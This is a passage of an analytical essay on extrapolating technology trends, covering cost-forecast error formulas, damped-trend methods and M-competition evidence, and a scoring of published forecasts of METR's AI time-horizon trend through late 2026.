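Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this model, a random walk, every shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead. METR instead fits a straight line, and under that approach the year after a surprisingly good one is expected to fall back to the line.

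The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has only estimated μ, from m past yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, these two sources of error add up to:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K² is the variance of each yearly change and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the slope, because the average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the past record, and at longer horizons error in the slope adds more variance than future shocks do. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the bracket is 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the variance comes from the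 slope. With 33 past changes, the bracket is about 20 + 12, and the slope's share falls to about three-eighths.

The mean square of the actual errors was about twice what the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra parameter, shared by all the technologies and chosen to match the observed errors.

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over 33 past yearly changes, the logarithm of their cost had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year (μ = −0.10), with a standard deviation of 0.15 (K). The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The standard error in the logarithm of the cost is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76, which the correction for runs raises to 1.03. The 95% band is then 2 cents to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that panels in 2030 would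 be no cheaper than in 2013.

That is a wide range for one of the most steadily improving technologies. The date is also uncertain. Dividing the standard error by the yearly change of 0.10 gives about ten years, so the price could easily reach 15 cents a decade early or late. Transistors improved five times as fast (μ was −0.50) with shocks only 1.6 times as large, and the same calculation gives an error of about three years. A trend therefore predicts dates better when its yearly change is large relative to its shocks. Faster improvement doesn't guarantee this, because the faster technologies in the collection were generally also more erratic.

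Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon about as the corrected formula predicts. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts were not significantly too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this. Forecasts improved when they used more past data, at least up to 16 past changes in cost, which suggests that the older data were still relevant.

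Farmer and Lafond's error bands partly answer the objection that trend forecasts ignore plateaus. Several of the 53 series in their collection contain clear breaks, and they included the forecasts ruined by those breaks among the errors they used to check the bands. The central forecast still has no ceiling, but the band around it allows for trends flattening about as often, and as severely, as they did in the collection. Forecasters can't use the band to predict when a particular trend will break, but they can use it to estimate how wrong they are likely to be if they ignore that possibility, provided their trend resembles those in the collection.

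### How the technologies got into the sample

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They say they dropped them because they wanted to study technologies that improve.

But they tested for improvement over each whole series, including the later years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably fail the test, and one of the worst failures of extrapolation would be left out of the record. This selection makes trends look more persistent than they are, and nobody can work out by how much from the 53 technologies that passed.

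The original 66 were not a random sample either. The researchers used what was available in the literature, and a large share of the series are for chemicals, from a book published in 1972. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the chemical industry's raw materials. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the collection and got similar results, but this can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection.

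Among technologies that did keep improving, the pace was steady enough to forecast, with errors of a predictable size. This does not show that a technology that is improving now will keep improving.

Extrapolation can predict stagnation as well as progress. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and a forecaster who extended its flat trend would have done well. The price of solar panels, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The alternative to extrapolation has often been expert opinion, but for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

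### Costs against time and costs against production

People who would rather forecast causes can object that time doesn't make anything cheaper. A popular alternative is the experience curve, also called Wright's law after a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + a random shock

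In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this on 51 of the same technologies. For solar panels, they estimate that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 23% (ω = −0.38, and 2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77).

The experience curve forecasts used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this considerable advantage, they were only slightly better than a simple time trend.

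This is mostly because a running total smooths out good and bad years, so cumulative production tends to grow at a nearly constant rate even when yearly production jumps around. If that rate is r, cost changes by ω × r every year, which is a time trend. For solar panels, −0.38 × 0.318 is −0.121 a year, the same as the time trend.

The two methods would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, the experience curve would predict that costs fall half as fast, while the time trend would predict the same rate of decline as before. Technologies with smooth production histories offer little evidence about which forecast would be right. Lafond and colleagues also warn that the causation between production and cost is unsettled, because lower prices also increase sales, and that their sample is probably strongly biased.

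This counts against the view that forecasts based on causes are more accurate in ordinary times. Knowing about a supposed cause adds little to a forecast while that cause follows its own steady trend. It helps when the supposed cause is about to leave its trend, as Whitfill and colleagues expect computing power to do around 2028, and only if it really does affect what is being forecast.

### Damped trends

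Forecasters in business and economics have had less confidence that trends will persist. In tests on large collections of their data, mostly series such as sales, prices and employment, straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) proposed a remedy that became a standard benchmark.

They started from a common method that keeps a running estimate of a series' current level, S, and of its current step per period, T. The usual forecast adds T for every period ahead. Gardner and McKenzie shrink each successive step by a damping factor φ:

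forecast n periods ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) × T

If φ is 1, this is the ordinary straight line, and if φ is 0, the forecast is flat. For values in between, the bracket approaches φ/(1 − φ) as n grows. With φ at 0.9 that is 9, so the total future rise can never exceed nine times the current step. For a series now at 100 and rising by 10 per period:

| Periods ahead | Straight line | Damped, φ = 0.9 |
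|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 109 |
| 5 | 150 | 137 |
| 10 | 200 | 159 |
| 20 | 300 | 179 |
| Eventually | no limit | 190 |

The same method works on logarithms. If the current trend is one doubling per period, a damping factor φ of 0.9 allows at most nine more doublings, or 512-fold growth. This ceiling follows from φ, which the computer estimates from how erratic the trend has been so far, so the forecaster doesn't have to look for a bend.

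Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, also interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods before a trend changes. This helps explain why damping can work even for trends that don't flatten gradually. Suppose a series rises by 10 every period, with a 10% chance each period that the rise stops for good. Growth doesn't slow gradually in any single future, but the average over all the futures is exactly the damped curve in the table, because the chance that the rise is still going after n periods is 0.9ⁿ. A forecaster can therefore damp a trend without expecting it to follow an S-curve.

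The evidence comes largely from the M competitions, forecasting contests named after their organizer, Spyros Makridakis. The organizers hold back the last part of each time series and score forecasts against it. Gardner and McKenzie used the 1,001 series of the 1982 contest and found that damping the trend cut the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. Damping made little difference one period ahead (8.3% against 8.7%), but eighteen periods ahead the errors were 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without. Choosing better starting values for the straight-line method mattered more than damping, reducing its average error from 22.9% in the original contest to 18.1%.

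Later contests mostly supported caution in extending trends. The winning method in M3, which had 3,003 series, was equivalent to projecting forward with only half the slope of a fitted line. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) puts "dampen trends/growth rates" first among its lessons from M4, which had 100,000 series. Combining forecasts also helped. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.

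The scoring didn't favor cautious forecasts, either. One of the main measures divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, and Castle and colleagues point out that this penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%.

But damping helped most where trends were erratic. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined more closely, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of these, and on average it did about as well as the straight line. A rival system that damped every trend produced forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong. Gardner accepts that even the damped trend may forecast too little growth for such series, though he still recommends trying it first.

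The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because Farmer and Lafond kept only series with a clear trend, while the M competitions included thousands with a weak trend or none. A forecaster with a new trend has to judge which collection it resembles, and how steady the trend has been so far is only a partial guide.

### When is caution conservative?

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, try to determine when forecasters should damp a trend. They recommend being conservative, which they define as staying consistent with everything known about the situation rather than always forecasting the smallest change. Across eight papers that measured the effect, damping unstable trends cut errors by 12% on average. But they say that damping Moore's law would not be conservative without strong evidence that its causes had weakened, because the trend had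 held for half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist.

The principle is reasonable, but the example soon became outdated. In July 2015, a few months after the paper appeared online, Intel's chief executive said that new generations of its chips were arriving about every two and a half years instead of every two. Progress had slowed but not plateaued, and modest damping would have improved the forecast.

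Armstrong and colleagues also advise damping the trend when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, this is when uncertainty about the slope becomes the main source of forecast error. Armstrong and colleagues cite only one study as direct evidence for the rule, and it covers first-year sales of new drugs, with 13 weeks of data. Gardner thinks the rule is too cautious because forecasters often have little relevant history but good reasons to expect growth.

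Armstrong and colleagues disagree more sharply with Gardner about how to treat a recent trend that departs from a long one. Armstrong and colleagues would use the longest relevant series and, if the two trends point in different directions, adjust the recent one toward the long one. Gardner knows of no evidence for this and points out that every lasting change looks like a short-term departure at first. The choice of period can reverse a forecast. One study that Armstrong and colleagues cite predicted rising fertility when it extrapolated from five years of data and falling fertility when it extrapolated from 30.

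Gardner quotes a warning from Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published business forecasts and found that the largest errors came from those based on accelerating growth. Acceleration may still continue, but this finding is a reason to put wider error bands on a forecast that relies on the newest and steepest part of a curve.

### Famous failures in both directions

Arguments about plateaus usually rely on famous cases instead of large samples. Both sides have good ones:

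| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power, in an International Energy Agency scenario | 16% of the world's electricity in 2050 | About 7% by 2024, up from 1% in 2015 |
| Solar power, extending the trend | 20% of the world's energy by 2027 | Far less, since 7% of electricity is under 2% of energy |
| South Korean birth rate, in United Nations projections | A leveling off | A fall to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 |
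| Airspeed record, extending 1945–76 | About 28,000 km/h in 2026 | Still 3,530 km/h |
| World population, by a formula from 1960 | Infinite in November 2026 | About 8.3 billion |

These cases show that forecasters can be badly wrong in either direction. They don't show which error is more common, because people retell them for the size of the mistake and don't collect the plateaus that arrived when predicted. Measuring how often each error occurs requires choosing cases before their outcomes are known, which is roughly what the M competitions do. The individual cases are more useful for showing how forecasts fail.

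The solar forecasts come from the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), not from a "World Energy Organization", as Astral Codex Ten says. The reports repeatedly projected that new installations would level off, but installations kept growing. There were good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the cost of storing power for the night. It is also a little unfair to judge the projections as forecasts, because the IEA presents them as scenarios that depend on policy, not as predictions.

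The scenario in the table was one of its optimistic ones. Yet if solar power's share of electricity rises by only one percentage point a year from 2024, it will reach 16% in about 2033, some 17 years earlier than in the scenario. Farmer and Lafond compared that scenario with a simple extrapolation of solar energy's growth, which was also wrong, because solar power grew enormously but not at its earlier pace. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The scenario therefore predicted a plateau too early, while the extrapolation extended the trend too far.

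The birth-rate projections correctly showed the decline levelling off, but they got the date wrong. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so a steady decline must flatten at some point, and South Korea's rate rose slightly in 2024.

The table's airspeed forecast is what the trend would have given, whether or not anyone made that forecast at the time. The official record rose from 976 km/h in November 1945 to 3,530 km/h in July 1976, doubling about every 17 years. Three more doublings would have brought it to roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit by now. A forecaster in 1976 would have had 31 years of fairly steady data and little warning of a plateau. The forecast also depends on which aircraft are counted, since the rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967 but doesn't count toward the record for jets.

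The population formula is the most instructive failure, because it worked for so long. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* in 1960, after fitting a hyperbola to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

A formula for world population published in 1960 predicts that the population will become infinite on 13 November 2026. The formula was still close thirty years after publication, giving 5.0 billion for 1990, when the real figure was about 5.3 billion. But it gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the real figure was about 6.2 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when it was less than 8 billion.

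The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate. Under the formula, the population grows by 0.99/(2026.87 − year) per year, so growth should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Instead, it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1.8% by 1990. Someone who compared only the population totals in 1990 would still have thought the formula was doing well, a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall.

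## How forecasts of continued growth and of a plateau in AI have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter track record than forecasts of solar power or world population. But since March 2025, several people have published forecasts of the time horizon with specific dates, and METR has measured enough new models to score them.

### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling every 212 days, or about seven months. They also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though this was based on data from only six models. The table gives a forecast for each rate, using four months for the faster one. Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

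| Model | Date | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
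| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 8 hours | 37 hours | About a work week |

The seven-month trend forecast turned out to be too low. It still looked accurate when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, which METR called an "on-trend improvement". Five days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, whose horizon was more than twice the forecast. Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly four times the forecast. The trend predicted a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, over a year after a model actually reached it.

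Measurement error doesn't explain the forecast's miss. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is well above 3.1 hours. The estimate for tasks that had never been public was also higher, at slightly over seven hours.

The starting estimate may also have been too low. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its time horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. METR had only six samples in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Even if the true starting horizon was two hours, the trend of doubling every seven months would have given only about six hours for Opus 4.6.

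The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues report rapid improvement and add that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That doubling time is about 110 days, which amounts to tenfold growth a year and falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the 40-hour figure is rough.

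The four-month forecast was close over the full 20 months, giving 37 hours where METR found about 40. It was less accurate in between, 70% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 40% too low for Opus 4.6. In March 2025, though, forecasters had no good way to know that six recent models were a better guide than the whole series. Adjusting the recent trend toward the long one, as Armstrong and colleagues would have done, would have made this forecast worse.

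Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, with 80% confidence. That period has not begun, but the forecast already looks too late. Going from a work week to a working month takes only about two doublings. At the current pace, they would be complete by mid-2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, they would be complete by early 2028, still before the interval begins. The forecast can now be right only if growth slows to about one doubling a year.

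### The logistic curve and the models that came after it

Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to METR's data, and it implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Opus 4.5 was the first test of that ceiling. METR's estimate for the model was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, the same ones used for the data in the fit, so the change of tasks in January 2026 can't explain why the model exceeded the ceiling. But the estimate was very uncertain, and one such result could have been a fluke.

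The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve, because the lower end of its interval is above the curve's ceiling. METR published the estimate on 20 February 2026, the same month the preprint came out. By November, the reported horizon was at least ten times that ceiling.

Their two-part model allowed for two doublings, or slightly more, after Opus 4.5, which would bring the horizon to a little over 21 hours. That is about half of what METR reported in November. This failure is less decisive because the human completion times are rough, which could account for much of a twofold gap.

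Given Ge and colleagues' disclaimers, it would be unfair to call the curve a failed prediction. People have cited it as evidence that AI progress has passed its inflection point, but it can no longer support that claim.

### Four forecasts, three of them too low

In September 2025, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend in the blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* and forecast that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If that means an eight-hour time horizon, Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026 on METR's central estimate, though not on the tasks that had never been public. The forecast was right that a long horizon would come soon and, if anything, was a few months too cautious.

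At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research thought very fast progress was possible, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, slower than the 135 days he estimated for 2025 but faster than the historical 210. That would put a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

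Progress sped up soon afterward. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, a 170-day doubling time gives 4.8 hours for the date of Opus 4.6 and 15.5 hours for November 2026, compared with METR's figures of 12 and roughly 40 hours. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecast, because GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on METR's January 2026 tasks than on the original ones. Starting from the longer horizon gives 7.4 and 24 hours, which are still too low. Greenblatt was therefore too optimistic about early 2025 and too pessimistic about the months after.

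The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress. On its faster-than-exponential curve, models would complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2025, as a commenter pointed out in reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The longest that METR had published by the end of the year was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the curve was more than seven times too high. Only weeks later, the seven-month trend turned out to be far too low.

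When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was shaky, so she also looked at the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour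 tasks after ten more months of progress.

She was right about that, but she may have overcorrected. The reported 40 hours is at the top of her January range and less than half of her revised guess. METR may not have measured the strongest model yet, and the year isn't quite over, but for now her original forecast is closer.

Greenblatt and Cotra both made sensible updates to new evidence, and in both cases later results moved back the other way. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but we should expect such reversals if individual releases are a noisy guide to the trend. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, is so uncertain that the upper end of its interval is more than 12 times the lower end.

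### What the plateau calls actually claimed

The best-known early forecast of a plateau is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind all the models on METR's chart, trains large neural networks on data. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

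Marcus's claim was about one method, and he was hopeful about the alternative. But his forecast about that method was badly timed. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on MMLU. Today's systems do use conventional software as a tool, which is a step towards what Marcus wanted, but they still rely mainly on large neural networks.

The reports of late 2024 have held up better. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller advance than earlier ones had been, under the headline "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". Greenblatt's essay gives this some support, since it describes weaker returns than in the past from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

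But people who took the story to mean that AI was stalling overlooked the shift in strategy, which was also in the headline. OpenAI had already begun to train models to reason. The horizon then rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, an 18-fold increase.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off another round of doubts about continued progress. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in a *New Yorker* headline, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence was "now effectively proven wrong". The forecaster Peter Wildeford was more measured in his piece *GPT-5*, calling the model a small step for intelligence and most releases since GPT-4 incremental, apart from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

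Wildeford's description fits METR's numbers. GPT-5's horizon was about a quarter longer than the 1 hour 50 minutes of Grok 4, the previous best model, and a third above the seven-month trend. GPT-5 could be a small improvement on a rival released a few weeks earlier and still be above the trend because earlier models were above it too. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the trend did not imply.

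GPT-5 was a poor test of whether making models larger had stopped improving them. Greenblatt thought it probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model, and a commenter on that essay suggested that OpenAI had aimed to match its competitors with the smallest model it could.

These three people also made different claims. Newport asked whether AI would keep improving, and six months later Opus 4.6 had five times GPT-5's horizon. Krishnan made a claim about how soon AI would reach a particular level. Progress could continue at full speed and still take ten years to reach it, so longer horizons are evidence against his claim only to the extent that they make a short wait more likely.

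One method can yield less while AI as a whole keeps improving, as happened after 2024. Anyone who predicts a plateau because one method is yielding less also has to argue that no other method will make up the difference. People who publicly predicted a plateau in 2024 and 2025 often left out that argument.

### How forecasts from causes have done

Forecasters who reason from the drivers of progress have also had trouble predicting dates. Kokotajlo expected the boost from reinforcement learning to start fading around December 2025. Almost a year later, METR's doubling time is 3.6 months, with no sign of a return to the earlier, slower pace.

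But that figure comes from a fit across many models and could hide a recent slowdown. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 by November is 1.7 doublings, or one every five and a half months at the slowest. Measured from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours the previous November, growth is 2.9 doublings, or one every four months at the slowest. Whether growth has slowed since February therefore depends largely on how far we trust the February estimate, which is for Opus 4.6. Another year of data may show that Kokotajlo was right about the mechanism but wrong about the date.

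The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues looks worse. It has the horizon reaching one month only in 2033, which would require the next two doublings to take more than six years. The slowdown they expect begins only around 2028, and the horizon may already have passed a month by then. However, they said their forecast would stop applying once AI could speed up research without more chips.

There are signs that AI has begun to speed up AI progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less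 than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

This miss is unusual because the forecasters are scoring themselves against another organization's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true speed-up is near 1.3 times, the model did much better than it appears.

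Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts much earlier, and they name the METR report as the biggest reason. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. We will be able to check these forecasts fairly soon.

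Other critics dispute how accurate the forecasts have been. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds far shorter time horizons for that work. On this evidence, even the accurate forecasts hold only for the kind of task METR uses.

### How much twenty months can prove

METR, Schrittwieser, Greenblatt and Cotra all forecast the same series, and their forecasts were all too low mainly because the horizon rose so fast in the winter of 2025–26. Their results therefore reflect one surprise rather than four separate successes for people who expected progress to continue. Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation more broadly, on 53 technologies, but many of their forecasts also overlapped.

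A trend lasting 20 months is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI progress has a 10% or a 20% chance of stalling each year. The trend would have an 84% chance of lasting from March 2025 to November 2026 if the yearly risk is 10%, and a 69% chance if it is 20%. Seeing the trend last should therefore raise our confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to about 55%. Adding more forecasts about the same 20 months doesn't strengthen this evidence.

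Forecasters who always predict continued growth will be right every year until the trend ends, and those who always predict a plateau will be wrong until then. Someone extending the trend in the airspeed record would have looked reliable for three decades before 1976. Each failed plateau forecast is only weak evidence about the next one. We also hear about the worst forecasts on both sides far more often than about the unremarkable ones that were nearly right.

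METR's choice of models also adds noise. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A few months with little new on the chart can therefore mean that METR has not measured the latest models, rather than that progress has slowed.

The record is more useful for testing specific claims than for choosing between schools of forecasting. The claims that time horizons would level off at three or four hours and that progress on METR's tasks stalled with GPT-5 were both wrong. Within about a year, the seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of four and the *AI 2027* curve was too high by a factor of seven. A fourfold error in the time horizon shifts a forecast date by about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by 14 months if it doubles every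 seven. A forecaster who doesn't know which pace will hold has to allow for both.

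## What the vertical axis measures

A forecast that is too low by a factor of four in hours is two doublings too low on METR's logarithmic chart, and about 12 percentage points too low in the share of METR's tasks that a model can solve. The same error looks far worse in hours than in percentage points. Whether progress looks exponential, steady or flat also depends on the axis.

Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and keeps doubling. Suppose also that its odds of success on a task equal the horizon divided by the task's length, as METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly imply.

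| Doubling times elapsed | Horizon in hours | Number of doublings | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 89% |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 97% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings rises linearly, and the success rate on eight-hour tasks follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at three doubling times. Progress on eight-hour tasks therefore slows after the third doubling, while progress on 64-hour tasks speeds up until the sixth.

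If new models stopped being better, the trend would go flat on any of these axes. Claims that progress is slowing or speeding up depend more on the choice of axis, because they compare the sizes of two steps. They need an interval scale, such as Celsius for temperature, on which equal steps stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Claims that something has doubled also need a true zero, which Celsius lacks. 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio between the two numbers changes when the same temperatures are written as 68°F and 50°F.

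Ge and colleagues dated the inflection point of their logistic curve to June 2025, using a linear axis of minutes. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve bends downward throughout and has no inflection point.

### Six percentage points per doubling

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. We can usually tell which of two models is better, but not by how much, so the same progress can be exponential on one axis and linear on another.

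Lewis's main example uses METR's data. If we plot the share of METR's tasks each model completed against the model's release date, the chart looks very much like METR's logarithmic one, with a fairly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one since. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score, or 14 more of the suite's 228 tasks. At this rate, the whole suite covers nearly 17 doublings, roughly the range from a two-second task to a 60-hour one.

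Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take on hard problems:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

In the formula, the time a person needs for a task grows tenfold with each unit of difficulty and shrinks tenfold with each unit of the person's ability. Psychologists do find that completion times tend to vary by multiples, and METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If the formula is right and an AI handles tasks one unit harder each year, its horizon will grow tenfold each year, even though the difficulty rises at a constant rate.

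Reading the hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes.

Lewis considers the argument that a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as useful because employers pay by the hour, but finds only a loose connection between task length and usefulness. While the horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found that AI tools changed their speed by anywhere from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

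None of this shows that progress is linear, since Lewis doesn't think the straight line is any truer than the exponential. But it weakens the slogan about exponentials as much as it weakens the forecasters' chart. A horizon that doubles because models solve another 14 tasks doesn't itself use up any resource. The argument from finite resources applies directly to chips, electricity and money, whose units nobody disputes, and applies to the horizon only insofar as extending it requires them.

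### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The main alternative to measuring in hours is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method because most tests max out too quickly to show long trends. The index assumes that a model's score on a test is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. When α is 1, a model two units above the test's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer finds the values that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 tests. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's capability was 2.7 on Epoch AI's earlier scale and is 150 on the current one.

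In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: this index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, so they count as speeding up only if they grow faster than exponentially. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly those of the next six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the process.

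For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis doesn't establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

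This is a proper out-of-sample test, which most claims about the shape of AI progress lack. But six of the eight curves can't represent a slowdown, whatever the data, so the test is better at distinguishing steady progress from acceleration than at finding a slowdown. It also can't show whether the units are right, because a distorted axis can produce a regular pattern that is easy to predict.

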